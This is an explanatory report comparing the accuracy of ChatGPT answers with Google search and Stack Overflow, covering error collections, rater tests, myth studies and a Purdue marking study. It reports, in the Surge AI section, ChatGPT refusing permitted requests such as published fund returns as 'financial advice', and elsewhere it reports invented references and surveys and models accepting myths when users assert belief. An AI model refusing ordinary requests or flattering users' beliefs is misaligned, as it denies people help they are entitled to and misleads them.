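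Some entries show errors that a careful reader could catch without looking anything up. Hannah Bast, for example, asked ChatGPT for people who were born and died on the same day of the year. It named five, but the birth and death dates it gave didn't match for any of them. George Washington's, for instance, were 22 February and 14 December.

In another entry, Alley Stoughton asked whether any two prime numbers differ by exactly 3. ChatGPT correctly listed 2 and 5, but also listed 3 and 6, 5 and 8, 11 and 14, and 17 and 20. It then claimed to prove that there are infinitely many such pairs. There is only one, because two numbers that differ by 3 can't both be odd, and 2 is the only even prime.

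Other mistakes could have done harm. Andrew Sundstrom got dangerously bad medical advice about the painkiller fentanyl because ChatGPT got simple arithmetic wrong. John Warner got seven references from a related OpenAI model, all to works that did not exist.

The list is a poor sample of what people look up. Only five of the first 45 entries are labeled as misinformation or factual error. Most entries are puzzles about physics, logic or counting, and several come from earlier work by Davis and Marcus on what machines fail to understand. These puzzles help researchers learn what a model can't do, but few people would put them to Google or Stack Overflow.

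The entries also became outdated quickly. In one case, Davis noted that OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT so that it no longer produced the reported answer. Leading models now have little trouble with the kind of arithmetic and elementary reasoning on the list, but they still make factual errors, as the closed-book tests of 2026 show.

### How much an example can prove

A documented error proves that a system can make that error, which was useful to know in December 2022, when some users were treating ChatGPT's answers as unquestionable. An example with its exact wording also lets others repeat the question, and it can suggest what a proper test should include. But it can't show how often the error occurs, because nobody has counted the correct answers.

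ChatGPT had so many early users that both sides were bound to find impressive and ridiculous answers to share on Twitter, whether it was usually right or usually wrong. Suppose each of its first million users had begun with a factual question. At an error rate of 5%, 50,000 of them would have got a wrong answer on their first try, and at 95%, the same number would have got a right one.

People also choose what to share. If ChatGPT gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, its error rate would be 10%. But if people posted 20% of the wrong answers because they were funny or alarming, and 1% of the right ones, they would post 20 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Someone who saw only the posts would think ChatGPT was wrong 69% of the time. Enthusiasts who post their successes can make it seem more reliable than it is.

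Thompson is unusually open about how these errors were found. Thompson's first question, about Hobbes, got a wrong answer by "dumb luck", so that error was not picked from many attempts. For arithmetic, Thompson admits having had to "work a little harder" to make ChatGPT fail, and it eventually got 4,839 + 3,948 − 45 wrong. Thompson also reports that ChatGPT was much better at arithmetic than GPT-3, the model it was developed from, which a reader who saw only that sum would not learn.

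Enthusiasts also selected their examples. Tsai's (2022) collection of early reactions, *ChatGPT*, includes a user who declared "Google is done" and invited readers to compare some answers. It also includes a report by Gaelan Steele, who gave ChatGPT the free-response section of a 2022 school exam in computer science and reported a score of 32 out of 36. This report is more informative because Steele did not pick the individual questions, so the score reflects failures as well as successes. However, it covers only one exam and does not show how a search engine or a forum would have done.

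Nearly all the early reports lacked a comparison with search engines, so even an accurate error rate for ChatGPT would not have shown which source was more reliable. Thompson didn't publish a Google search about Hobbes, and the spreadsheet had no column for search engine results.

### The strike over detecting AI text

Stack Overflow could enforce its ban only if moderators could recognise ChatGPT's writing. In 2023 this dependence on moderators' judgement led to an open conflict with the company that runs the site. Moderators had begun removing AI-written posts on many of the 173 question-and-answer sites in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

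On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop, and the next day it published a somewhat different version of the policy. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on a sister site for system administrators, moderators could no longer act on a post for seeming AI-written, even if a detection tool flagged it, and AI-written posts were allowed if they met the other rules.

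The company blamed moderators for relying on automatic detectors and driving away newcomers. Moderators replied that they had relied mainly on their own rules of thumb. The company's concern was reasonable, since a false accusation can cost an honest newcomer their account. But under its policy, moderators again had to judge each answer on its merits, the work that had overwhelmed the volunteers in December.

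Moderators and other contributors went on strike on 5 June, leaving spam and other unwanted posts to pile up. In an open letter, they accused the company of letting false information and plagiarism spread.

AI was the immediate cause of the strike, but relations with the company were already bad. Wu and colleagues studied 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning or a clear explanation. A former moderator said that if the AI problem had come in 2015, there probably would have been no strike. Only 14 of the 195 people approached agreed to be interviewed, so they may have felt more strongly than most. Even so, the earlier distrust makes the strike weak evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong.

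The moderators and the company reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. It "significantly improved" moderators' ability to deal with AI content, according to *Special thanks to Mithical*, a post thanking one of the negotiators. At the moderators' request, the company did not publish the signs moderators would use to identify AI text, because posters would then have known what to avoid. The developer news site DevClass reported that moderation seemed to have returned to normal.

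### A lasting ban and the company's own AI

The temporary ban became a lasting one. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarises the further reasons the site's help page now gives for it. These are that users expect people to have written the answers they read, that AI can't reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI's answer may already have asked for one. The last reason would apply even if every AI answer were correct, because copying one to Stack Overflow would add little for someone who could get it elsewhere in seconds.

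Meanwhile, the company was building AI products. It introduced a Question Assistant to help people phrase questions, and Stack Exchange tried out AI-written answers. In 2026 it opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can exchange and verify solutions. Another product, Stack Internal, gives a business's employees and AI programs access to its internal knowledge and asks human experts to check that knowledge when necessary. The company described both products in a reply to reports of its decline, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). It also licenses the site's questions and answers to AI developers.

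These products are more consistent with the ban than they may seem. The company's selling point is that people have checked its content, and that claim would be less convincing if unchecked AI answers filled the public site.

### The fall in new questions

The larger threat to Stack Overflow was that people stopped asking questions there. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives question counts from Stack Exchange's public database.

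| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, so they change with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave a count that had dropped to 1,175 by the time Cornelißen checked. Older months have had longer to lose questions, which suggests the true fall is even steeper than the counts show.

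The decline began before ChatGPT, with monthly questions falling by 47% between their peak and November 2022. Cornelißen reports that many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its harsh tone towards beginners. But that drop took more than eight years, and questions then fell by 84% in the next two. The old complaints can explain why people were ready to leave, but they hardly explain why so many left in those two years.

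Studies of the first months after ChatGPT's launch suggest that it contributed to the fall in questions. Sharma and Li used subject tags to examine 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after the launch, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. If people had just grown tired of the site, both kinds should have fallen. The pattern makes more sense if programmers took routine questions to ChatGPT and kept unusual ones for people. The total number of questions has since collapsed, however, so most of the unusual ones have gone too.

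Other researchers studied which users were leaving. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Burtch and colleagues that generative AI reduced activity on Stack Overflow, particularly among new users. They also cite Li and Kim, who found that both the number and the quality of answers fell, particularly among heavy users. More recently, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). A forum that loses its experts is less able to correct answers.

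This does not prove that ChatGPT's answers were more accurate than the forum's. People may switch because replies are instant and nobody scolds them for asking, and they have no reason to switch back if they miss the errors. But programmers' choices are better evidence of accuracy than choices in most subjects, because it is usually obvious when code fails. If programmers had kept getting useless code, they probably would not have stayed away from the forum for four years.

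The decline also makes Stack Overflow a weaker alternative to chat assistants. As Cornelißen points out, a reply in a private chat helps only the person who asked, because nobody else can read it. Stack Overflow's old answers remain online, but with fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, the site has little to offer on recent software and fewer people to notice when old answers go out of date. AI developers also trained their models on those public answers, and, as Cornelißen says, it is an open question whether documentation and code can replace them as training material.

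### Using AI answers without trusting them

Programmers adopted AI tools faster than they came to trust them. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 90,000 developers, 77% had a favorable view of AI tools, but only 42% trusted their accuracy. The share using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

A programmer can doubt a tool in general and still use it for code that is easy to test. The survey question measures opinions about accuracy, and someone who doubts AI answers on principle may still miss a particular error.

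Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses to its 2026 survey. According to the company's reply on Slashdot, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. The company added that developers were asking harder questions and using the site to verify AI answers, but it did not say how many. Stack Overflow sells human-checked answers, so it has a reason to emphasize this use. People who answer its survey are also more likely than other programmers to still visit the site.

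## Side-by-side tests from the first weeks

A few early testers compared ChatGPT with other sources on the same questions. Gary Marcus tried two of a friend's questions and preferred Google. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate search results and AI answers, compared ChatGPT with Google on 500 searches and described ChatGPT as a threat to Google's existence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, compared ChatGPT's answers about popular myths with those of students and teaching staff. People on both sides of the argument cited these results.

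### A half-remembered poll and film

Marcus had already judged Google the winner of a first test on 1 December 2022. At the end of the month, an author friend who had begun using ChatGPT to research a book supplied the questions for a second. The friend wanted two things that are hard to find by keyword: an opinion poll in which most Americans felt they constantly had to watch what they said, and an early-2000s British comedy film about Orthodox Jews.

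ChatGPT gave the friend "zero usable hits" and a good deal of advice against generalizing about groups. Marcus then tried YouChat, the search-oriented rival that Peskoff and Stewart also tested. For the film, it suggested *A Mighty Wind*, which is neither British nor about Orthodox Jews. For the poll, it described a 2019 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Marcus could find no such survey, and YouChat gave different figures when asked again. Perplexity, another new search tool, linked to a real study by the Pew Research Center, but that study was mainly about religion.

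Marcus found a more likely poll, a 2020 survey by the Cato Institute think tank, halfway down an ordinary page of search results. The friend confirmed it was the right one. Marcus never identified the film.

Google's victory therefore rests on one question. It also depended partly on Marcus, who read down the page, rejected the wrong polls and guessed which one the friend meant. People do use search engines this way, but a less patient searcher might have given up. The chat tools failed in different ways. ChatGPT's reply only wasted the friend's time, while YouChat's invented survey could have ended up in the book. Perplexity's answer was no better, but its link let Marcus see that it had the wrong study.

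Simple keyword search also does badly on questions like the one about the film. Researchers call them tip-of-the-tongue queries, and people often take them to forums set up for the purpose. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which search systems had to find the right Wikipedia article for each of 622 such queries. A system scored 1 for ranking the right article first, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth, and so on. The best system averaged 0.63, and the better of two standard keyword methods averaged 0.11. That keyword method left the right article out of its top thousand results for about half of the queries.

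By 2025, the best systems could handle many questions of this kind. But some entrants used language models that may have seen the test questions in training, and entrants were sure this had not happened for only 11 of the 32 entries.

### Five hundred searches

Surge AI wanted to know whether the impressive ChatGPT answers on Twitter were typical or the best few out of thousands. In December 2022 it asked 100 of its raters to take the five most recent "informational" queries from their search histories. To suit ChatGPT, the queries had to be answerable with knowledge from before 2022. The raters ran each query on Google again and put it to ChatGPT, sometimes in more conversational wording. They then rated both results and said which they preferred.

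The raters preferred ChatGPT on 42% of the queries and Google on 40%, but ChatGPT's answers were much less predictable in quality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT vs. Google*, ChatGPT received more "amazing" ratings than Google, but also more "pretty bad" and "horrible" ones.

A sign test shows whether a lead of two percentage points could be luck. The percentages correspond to 210 wins for ChatGPT, 200 for Google and 90 ties. The test leaves out the ties and measures how far the other results are from an even split:

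z = (210 − 200) / √(210 + 200) = 10 / 20.2 ≈ 0.49

If you tossed a fair coin 410 times, you would get a gap between heads and tails at least this large about two times in three. Researchers usually call a difference detectable only if z reaches 1.96, which would have taken 225 wins to 185. Surge AI's result therefore shows no detectable difference. It does not prove that the two were equally popular, because ChatGPT's true share of the decided queries could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 56%.

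The calculation also treats the 500 queries as independent, although each rater supplied five. A rater who disliked advertisements may have preferred ChatGPT every time. If every rater had favored the same source on all five queries, there would be only 100 independent opinions. The split would then be 42 to 40, and z would fall to 0.22.

Surge AI got a different result for coding, where raters preferred ChatGPT to Google on 70 of 100 queries. Even if Google won the other 30, a fair coin would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 attempts (z = (70 − 30) / √100 = 4). Surge AI did not explain who supplied or rated these queries, so they may not represent what programmers usually ask. But the result is consistent with programmers' later move away from Stack Overflow.

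### What the raters liked

Surge AI published four examples in which ChatGPT won and four in which it lost, with the raters' explanations. In all four of ChatGPT's wins, the rater thought Google had also supplied useful information.

One rater who wanted a risotto recipe felt sure that Google's results were "largely accurate", but disliked having to choose among so many, some of them buried in rambling anecdotes. Another asked how freezing rain differs from sleet and found the answer through Google on "trustworthy media sites", but still preferred ChatGPT because it explained the difference within seconds and answered a follow-up question about power lines. A software engineering student preferred ChatGPT's explanation of linked lists, a way of storing data, to a page that covered the same steps with illustrations and advertisements.

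The fourth rater planned to remove a load-bearing wall at home and asked how thick the replacement beam would need to be in a one-story house that gets snow. Google eventually led the rater to a helpful answer and gave slightly more information, but the rater judged ChatGPT "much better" because its summary was easier to digest and gave a good starting point for further study. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the rater checked whether a beam chosen on ChatGPT's advice would hold up the house.

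When ChatGPT lost, the trouble was what it said or declined to say:

- It sent someone who wanted tweets from a particular date to a button that was not on Twitter's homepage, and suggested that the search bar might not be able to find tweets by date. It can, and Google's results explained how.
- It got the format of a book citation wrong, putting the title before the author and in quotation marks instead of italics.
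- It told a rater that nobody could know the breed of Brian Griffin, the dog in the cartoon *Family Guy*, because he is fictional. An early episode identifies him as a Labrador.
- It declined to say which exchange-traded funds had earned the most, partly because it was not supposed to give financial advice. The rater had asked for published figures, not advice.

Surge AI chose these examples, so they can't show how common each kind of result was. But they suggest that ChatGPT tended to win on presentation and lose on content. If so, the 42% and 40% reflect different strengths, and the near-tie in preference could hide a difference in accuracy.

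Some raters gave their impressions after using ChatGPT for several more days. One liked getting a single simple answer to a simple question, such as the square root of 9. Another preferred Google for everything because ChatGPT struggled with anything that was not very common knowledge. It could not identify Seven Stones Reef or give the number of Grammys Tracy Chapman had won. When the rater asked for buildings in the style of the Barbican, a concrete complex in London, it suggested the Sydney Opera House and then resisted correction. Kalai and colleagues' theory would later predict roughly this kind of failure, on details that few texts mention.

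### Whether the comparison was fair

The raters knew which answer came from ChatGPT. It was new and famous in December 2022, which may have made its answers seem more impressive or made some raters look harder for mistakes. One rater said that a little Italian in the risotto recipe made the program seem to have a personality. A blind rating would have reduced this effect, although raters could probably still have recognized search results from the list of links.

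The raters had the advantage of judging their own queries, so they knew what they had wanted to find out. But Surge AI didn't give them reference answers, so they could easily miss a plausible mistake. They did catch the errors about Twitter and book citations, where they could compare ChatGPT's answers with Google's results. The test can't show how many errors they missed in ChatGPT's 210 wins.

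The choice of queries favored Google in some ways and ChatGPT in others. The queries came from people's search histories, so people had already thought them worth asking a search engine, and some raters may have remembered what Google had found. But the rules excluded recent events and queries that were not informational. Surge AI's introduction includes the weather and new restaurants among the things a search tool should help with, and ChatGPT could not have competed on either. ChatGPT may also have benefited a little because queries were reworded for it but not for Google.

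Surge AI also had a commercial interest. It sells human ratings to companies that build search engines and language models, and it ended its post by offering to help them match ChatGPT. This does not mean it altered the figures, and it published ChatGPT's failures alongside its successes. But its conclusion that a new technology had "toppled" Google's 24 years of expertise goes far beyond a result of 42% to 40%.

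### Recipes, beams and footnotes

Readers who discussed the test online focused on whether people could check the answers. One would not follow a risotto recipe from ChatGPT, because any part of it might be invented, but would happily follow one found through Google, even in a more annoying format. The same reader thought the beam question was a more serious case of this problem, and suggested getting an overview from ChatGPT and then verifying the details with Google. This reader considered code a better use for ChatGPT because programmers have to test it anyway.

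Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT's risotto contained garlic, which the traditional Italian recipe does not include. The difference is minor, but the rater who had praised the recipe didn't mention it.

Others objected that the queries left out much of what people use Google for, such as finding a particular website, a nearby restaurant or a translation. Programmers are also not typical users. A test comparing the two products as a whole would need to sample the real mix of queries. This objection doesn't affect Surge AI's narrower claim about informational queries, but it leaves the company's claim about Google's future unsupported.

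ChatGPT's defenders replied that Google's results are often doubtful too. They argued that a bad web page can be just as inaccurate as a hallucination and sound just as authoritative.

One participant in the discussion had once searched Google for how to put a table in a footnote in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and got page after page about putting a footnote in a table. Another participant tried ChatGPT, which answered that a table could go in a footnote and supplied code. The code ran without an error message, but no table appeared. The first participant still found this much less frustrating than Google's results, because ChatGPT's answer at least addressed the right question. In Surge AI's test, a reaction like this could have counted as a win for ChatGPT, although neither source had solved the problem.

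### False answers on the web

A later test by the programmer Dan Luu gave the defenders' reply some support. Luu put six queries to ChatGPT and five search engines, without an ad blocker, to see what an ordinary user would get. Three queries were for software, two were for explanations and one was for Vancouver's snow forecast for winter 2023. Luu graded the results on a six-step scale from "terrible" to "great".

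ChatGPT did better than Google on four queries and worse on two. Google's results for the snow forecast included a fake forecast site built to earn ad revenue. Other search results led to ad blockers that appeared to be scams, or to forum posts where people confidently gave wrong answers. Luu judged that Google and Bing returned somewhat more invented or similarly worthless material than ChatGPT.

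Six queries are far too few to settle the question, and Luu admits that the grading was subjective. Google did better only on the two requests for explanations (why wider tires grip better and why manufacturers keep shrinking transistors). ChatGPT did better where the web was full of people trying to sell something. Luu's test shows that the risotto reader can't trust Google on every search, but it doesn't show that readers are equally likely to believe both kinds of falsehood.

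### Blind votes since then

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to Surge AI's test, but it is much larger and hides the names of the systems. Users asked any question they liked on a website and voted on replies from two models. Nearly all the models could search the web. The site collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. It didn't include a conventional search engine, so the votes can't show whether people preferred chat to a page of links.

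Side-by-side tests show how far users' preferences can depart from accuracy. Users tended to vote for longer replies and for replies with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and replies with many citations may have had other merits. Still, votes are clearly not a check on accuracy, even when users don't know which system wrote each reply.

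*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined longer answers of the kind people want from an AI research assistant and found that human judges tended to prefer fewer but more diverse citations.

Only 19.3% of the questions in Search Arena were simple requests for a fact. The rest asked for things such as recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources, and many of those have no single correct answer. A user's preference may be the best measure available for such questions, but it is a poor way to judge a factual answer such as the width of a beam.

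### Myths about the mind

Mollick's test did have an answer key. In *Who believes more myths about humans*, Mollick reasoned that a program trained on human writing should do worst where people are most often wrong. For years, psychologists have used a list of 50 popular myths, including the belief that we use only 10% of our brains. Elizabeth Meinz and two colleagues had recently given 48 of them to psychology students, and Mollick gave ChatGPT the same statements. Mollick also used two lists, one about the brain and learning and one about teaching methods, from a survey of people who work in higher education.

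| Statements | Number | ChatGPT right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology myths | 48 | 85% | Final-year students 50%, introductory students 41% |
| The brain and learning | 23 | 87% | Instructional designers 68%, instructors 65%, administrators 60% |
| Teaching methods | 28 | 96% or 100% | Instructional designers 83%, administrators 81%, instructors 80% |

ChatGPT called rereading effective but added that it should be combined with other study methods. The last row gives a range because this answer may or may not count as an error.

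These scores are evidence against the view that ChatGPT merely repeated common beliefs. For example, 83% of the final-year students believed that subliminal messages sell products, but ChatGPT rejected the claim. It was still confidently wrong on some items. It twice said research had shown that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred learning style, and 95% of the final-year students made the same mistake.

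The psychology result is weaker than it looks, because every statement on the list is supposed to be false. A program that replied "false" to everything would score 100%, and one that guessed at random would match the final-year students. ChatGPT's score shows that it rejected more of the statements than the students did, but not that it was better at telling true statements from false ones. Mollick also disputed part of the answer key, arguing that ChatGPT was probably right about some of the seven statements it was marked wrong on, such as the one that psychiatric labels can stigmatize people.

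The list about the brain and learning is a better test because it mixes true statements with myths. One of ChatGPT's three errors on that list was to deny that men's brains are larger on average than women's, which is true. The figures for people are less reliable because they come from an online survey, the Online Learning Consortium's *Neuromyths and Evidence-Based Practices in Higher Education* (2019). Conversable Economist's *Neuromyths about the brain and learning* (2019) points out that the survey had a low response rate. If people interested in the subject were more likely to reply, the typical instructor would have scored even lower.

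The main problem with applying Mollick's test to the argument about Google is that it compared ChatGPT with students and teaching staff who gave their own beliefs, not with people who could look things up. Mollick mentions only one search, for "learning styles", and its first result promoted the same myth that ChatGPT had endorsed. The test is good evidence that asking ChatGPT could be better than relying on one's own memory of psychology, but it doesn't show whether it was better than searching.

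### The same myths in 2025

Researchers have since repeated both kinds of myth test with newer models. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, used all 50 psychology statements. Four models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, while two groups of students accepted 51% and 63%. This test also has the weakness that every statement on the list is false.

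The wording of the question mattered considerably. Models generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and fewer when the user expressed scepticism. Retrieval usually helped, even when it supplied only one passage from a collection of web text. It cut one Llama model's rate of accepting myths from 8% to 0%, but raised Gemini's from 8% to 10%. When Koopman and Zuccon instead supplied a passage arguing for the myth, Gemini accepted 51% of the statements.

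People also rarely ask whether a myth is true. A teacher who believes in learning styles is more likely to ask for materials for "visual learners". In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (2025), Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested both kinds of question on three free chat assistants, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 20 myths about the brain. When asked directly, the assistants got 26% to 27% of the myths wrong, while teachers in earlier studies had usually got 40% to 60% wrong. When a teacher's request was based on a myth, the assistants failed to point it out in 51% to 66% of cases.

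Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only slightly. Telling the assistants to correct unsupported assumptions cut failures to between 14% and 24%, but a teacher who believes in learning styles has little reason to add that instruction.

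## Expert marking of answers to Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow's moderators gave no error rate when they banned ChatGPT's answers. The best-known attempt to measure one is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), a Purdue University study that first circulated in 2023. The study put 517 of the site's questions to ChatGPT, checked the replies sentence by sentence and found at least one error in 52% of the replies. Other researchers still quote this figure. A 2025 review, *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT*, gives it alongside an error rate of about 18% for the same model on a set of Python exercises. The two rates differ so much partly because the questions were different and partly because the studies counted different things as errors.

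### How the marking worked

Kabir and colleagues drew their questions from Stack Overflow's public data of March 2023. They took roughly equal numbers from the most viewed tenth of questions, the middle and the least viewed tenth. They also balanced the sample between questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, and among three types of question: how something works, how to do something, and why a piece of code fails. This stratified sample makes the groups easy to compare, but the overall figure does not describe a typical question. For instance, questions from the few months after the release make up almost half the sample.

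Two of the researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They opened a new chat for each question and kept only the first reply.

They then needed a codebook, a list of defined labels that markers attach to sentences. Four of its labels were for errors:

- **Conceptual:** ChatGPT misunderstood the question.
- **Factual:** it stated something untrue, such as that a function solves a problem when it doesn't.
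- **Code:** the sample code did not work or did not do what the asker wanted.
- **Terminology:** it used a technical term wrongly, for example by labelling Python code as Perl.

To see whether two people would apply the labels alike, the researchers used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

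A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If markers agreed on 90% of labels and chance alone would produce 40% agreement, kappa would be (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83. The two markers scored only 0.45 on their first 20 answers. After rewriting the codebook twice, they scored 0.83 on 20 new answers, a level researchers usually consider good.

They then divided the remaining answers between them, so most of the 517 had a single marker. The markers knew that ChatGPT had written the answers. The marking took 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer. The markers compared each reply with the accepted answer on Stack Overflow and also consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. 78% of the replies differed from the accepted answer in some way, but a reply could differ and still pass.

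### Where the errors were

| Questions | ChatGPT answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Most viewed | 45% |
| Middle | 54% |
| Least viewed | 58% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% |
| Posted after it | 58% |
| Why code fails | 55% |
| How to do something | 53% |
| How something works | 52% |

The differences between types of question could be due to chance, but the differences by popularity and date probably are not. Kabir and colleagues think ChatGPT did better where its training text covered the topic more fully, as Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict. ChatGPT still made a mistake on 47% of the older questions, even though many of them had probably been in that text with their accepted answers.

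The many obscure questions in the sample made ChatGPT look slightly worse. The most viewed questions averaged 28,750 views each, against 905 for the middle group and 42 for the least viewed, and they account for 97% of all views in the sample. Weighting each question by its views gives an error rate of about 45%.

The strict marking matters more. An answer with one wrong sentence counted as incorrect, however useful the rest was. Kabir and colleagues mention that some answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few bad lines, but they don't say how many of each. Some of the answers marked incorrect would have given people working code with a faulty explanation, so the 52% is not the share of answers that would have failed the person asking.

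Conceptual errors were the most common, appearing in 54% of the incorrect answers. Factual errors appeared in 36%, code errors in 28% and terminology errors in 12%, and some answers had more than one kind. An answer can have a conceptual error without containing a false statement. When someone asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other code can reach, ChatGPT instead explained the benefits of hiding a program's internal data. Kabir and colleagues point out that remedies for hallucination, such as checking statements against a source, would not help with a misunderstood question.

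Among the code errors, 48% were logic errors, and 39% came from misusing functions or libraries or calling ones that did not exist. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a programmer notices at once because the program won't run.

Kabir and colleagues also judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers wordy, meaning they repeated themselves, strayed off topic or included unnecessary background. They did not mark the human answers for wordiness, but those averaged 214 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 266 for ChatGPT's. The programmers who later compared both kinds of answer for the study rated the human ones 4.16 out of 5 for conciseness and ChatGPT's 3.69.

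### Three answers from the study

One person wrote that the "file upload area" of a web page was not working and pasted in the page's code. The person meant the control that visitors click to choose a file, but ChatGPT answered as if the file transfer were failing. It gave advice on setting the file's path, finding the file on the computer and browsers' rules about exchanging data between sites. The accepted answer was to give the control a suitable id, the name that other code uses to refer to it.

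In another case, a beginner's C++ program stored ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9, and let the user change one. The first test was meant to let valid positions through and the second to end the program if the position was out of range, but the program crashed instead.

The fault was in the first test, `i >= 0 || i < 10`, which checks whether the position is at least 0 *or* less than 10. Every number passes that test, so the program tried to store values outside its list. The accepted answer pointed this out and replaced "or" with "and".

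ChatGPT wrongly identified the second test, `i < 0 || i >= 10`, as the cause of the crash. Its proposed fix was to change the "or" to "and", so that the program would end only if the position was both below 0 and at least 10. ChatGPT described this as "not possible" but still offered the change as the solution. The change would have left the original fault in place and disabled the only check that worked. A beginner who tried it would soon have seen that the program still crashed, but might not have known which part of the explanation to doubt.

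Kabir and colleagues use a third answer to illustrate wordiness. The user had listed three ways of checking whether a variable exists in JavaScript and asked which was best. The accepted answer named one, while ChatGPT went through all three and concluded that it depended on the case. ChatGPT also said that the simplest check treats zero and empty text as true. JavaScript treats them as false, and this kind of error is easy to miss in a long, orderly answer.

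### How sure the answers sounded

Critics had complained since December 2022 that ChatGPT was confidently wrong. To study its tone, Kabir and colleagues took another 2,000 questions at random, collected ChatGPT's answers automatically and ran both sets of answers through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words by category. Kabir and colleagues report each result as the relative difference between the averages:

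(ChatGPT's average − human average) / human average

| Category | ChatGPT compared with people | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Words of power | +23% | No |
| "Clout", a score for confident and influential language | +13% | No |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | −10% | No |
| Words such as "should" and "would" | −36% | No |
| Words of certainty, such as "always" | −4% | Yes |
| Words about risk, such as "danger" | −7% | Yes |

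ChatGPT sounded sure because it used more of the language of authority and left out many of the small signs of doubt that people include, such as "I guess". It used insistent words like "always" about as often as people did. Kabir and colleagues add that human answers warned of side effects more often, but the difference in words about risk is too small to support that claim.

The averages mix right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether ChatGPT hedged more when it was wrong, which one would need to know to judge its calibration. It is also unclear whether the people on Stack Overflow hedged in the right places. The program counts "perhaps" without distinguishing doubt about the solution from uncertainty about what the asker meant.

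### Twelve programmers and eight questions

Kabir and colleagues next tested whether programmers would notice the errors. They recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions and completed about five. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, in random order and in the same format. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

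Readers failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. Combined with the earlier finding that 52% of answers contained an error, this suggests that readers would miss an error in about 20 of every 100 answers. The 20 is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from very different samples.

Programmers at work might miss fewer errors than the participants did, or more. The participants knew they were supposed to judge correctness, and they had a second answer for comparison. Four said they used it to decide which answer made more sense. But they had only about four minutes per question and no program of their own that a wrong answer would break. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The study found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but twelve participants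 may be too few to reveal one.

The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. This is less alarming than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. If participants had chosen without regard to correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong.

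The study collected 56 pairs of ratings, and participants preferred ChatGPT in about 20 of them. About 15 of those 20 answers were wrong, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if participants had chosen without regard to correctness. That difference could easily be due to chance, so 20 choices are too few to show that programmers preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers to its right ones. The figures do suggest that these programmers did not choose ChatGPT's answers for their correctness.

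The participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, mostly from its formal style and length. Hiding the source therefore only partly worked, and some of the preference for human answers may have come from distrust of ChatGPT.

### Nobody marked the human answers

The study's main weakness is that the accepted answers served as the reference answers. Kabir and colleagues did not check them sentence by sentence for the same four kinds of error. If they had found errors in 10% of the accepted answers, ChatGPT's 52% error rate would have been 42 percentage points higher. If they had found errors in 40%, the gap would have been 12 points. The study therefore provides considerable evidence about ChatGPT's error rate but almost none about how it compares with Stack Overflow's.

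Using accepted answers this way could also distort the 52% figure. A marker might fail a correct reply because it contradicted a faulty accepted answer, or pass a reply that repeated the fault. The markers reduced this risk by using documentation, but the study doesn't report how often they overruled an accepted answer.

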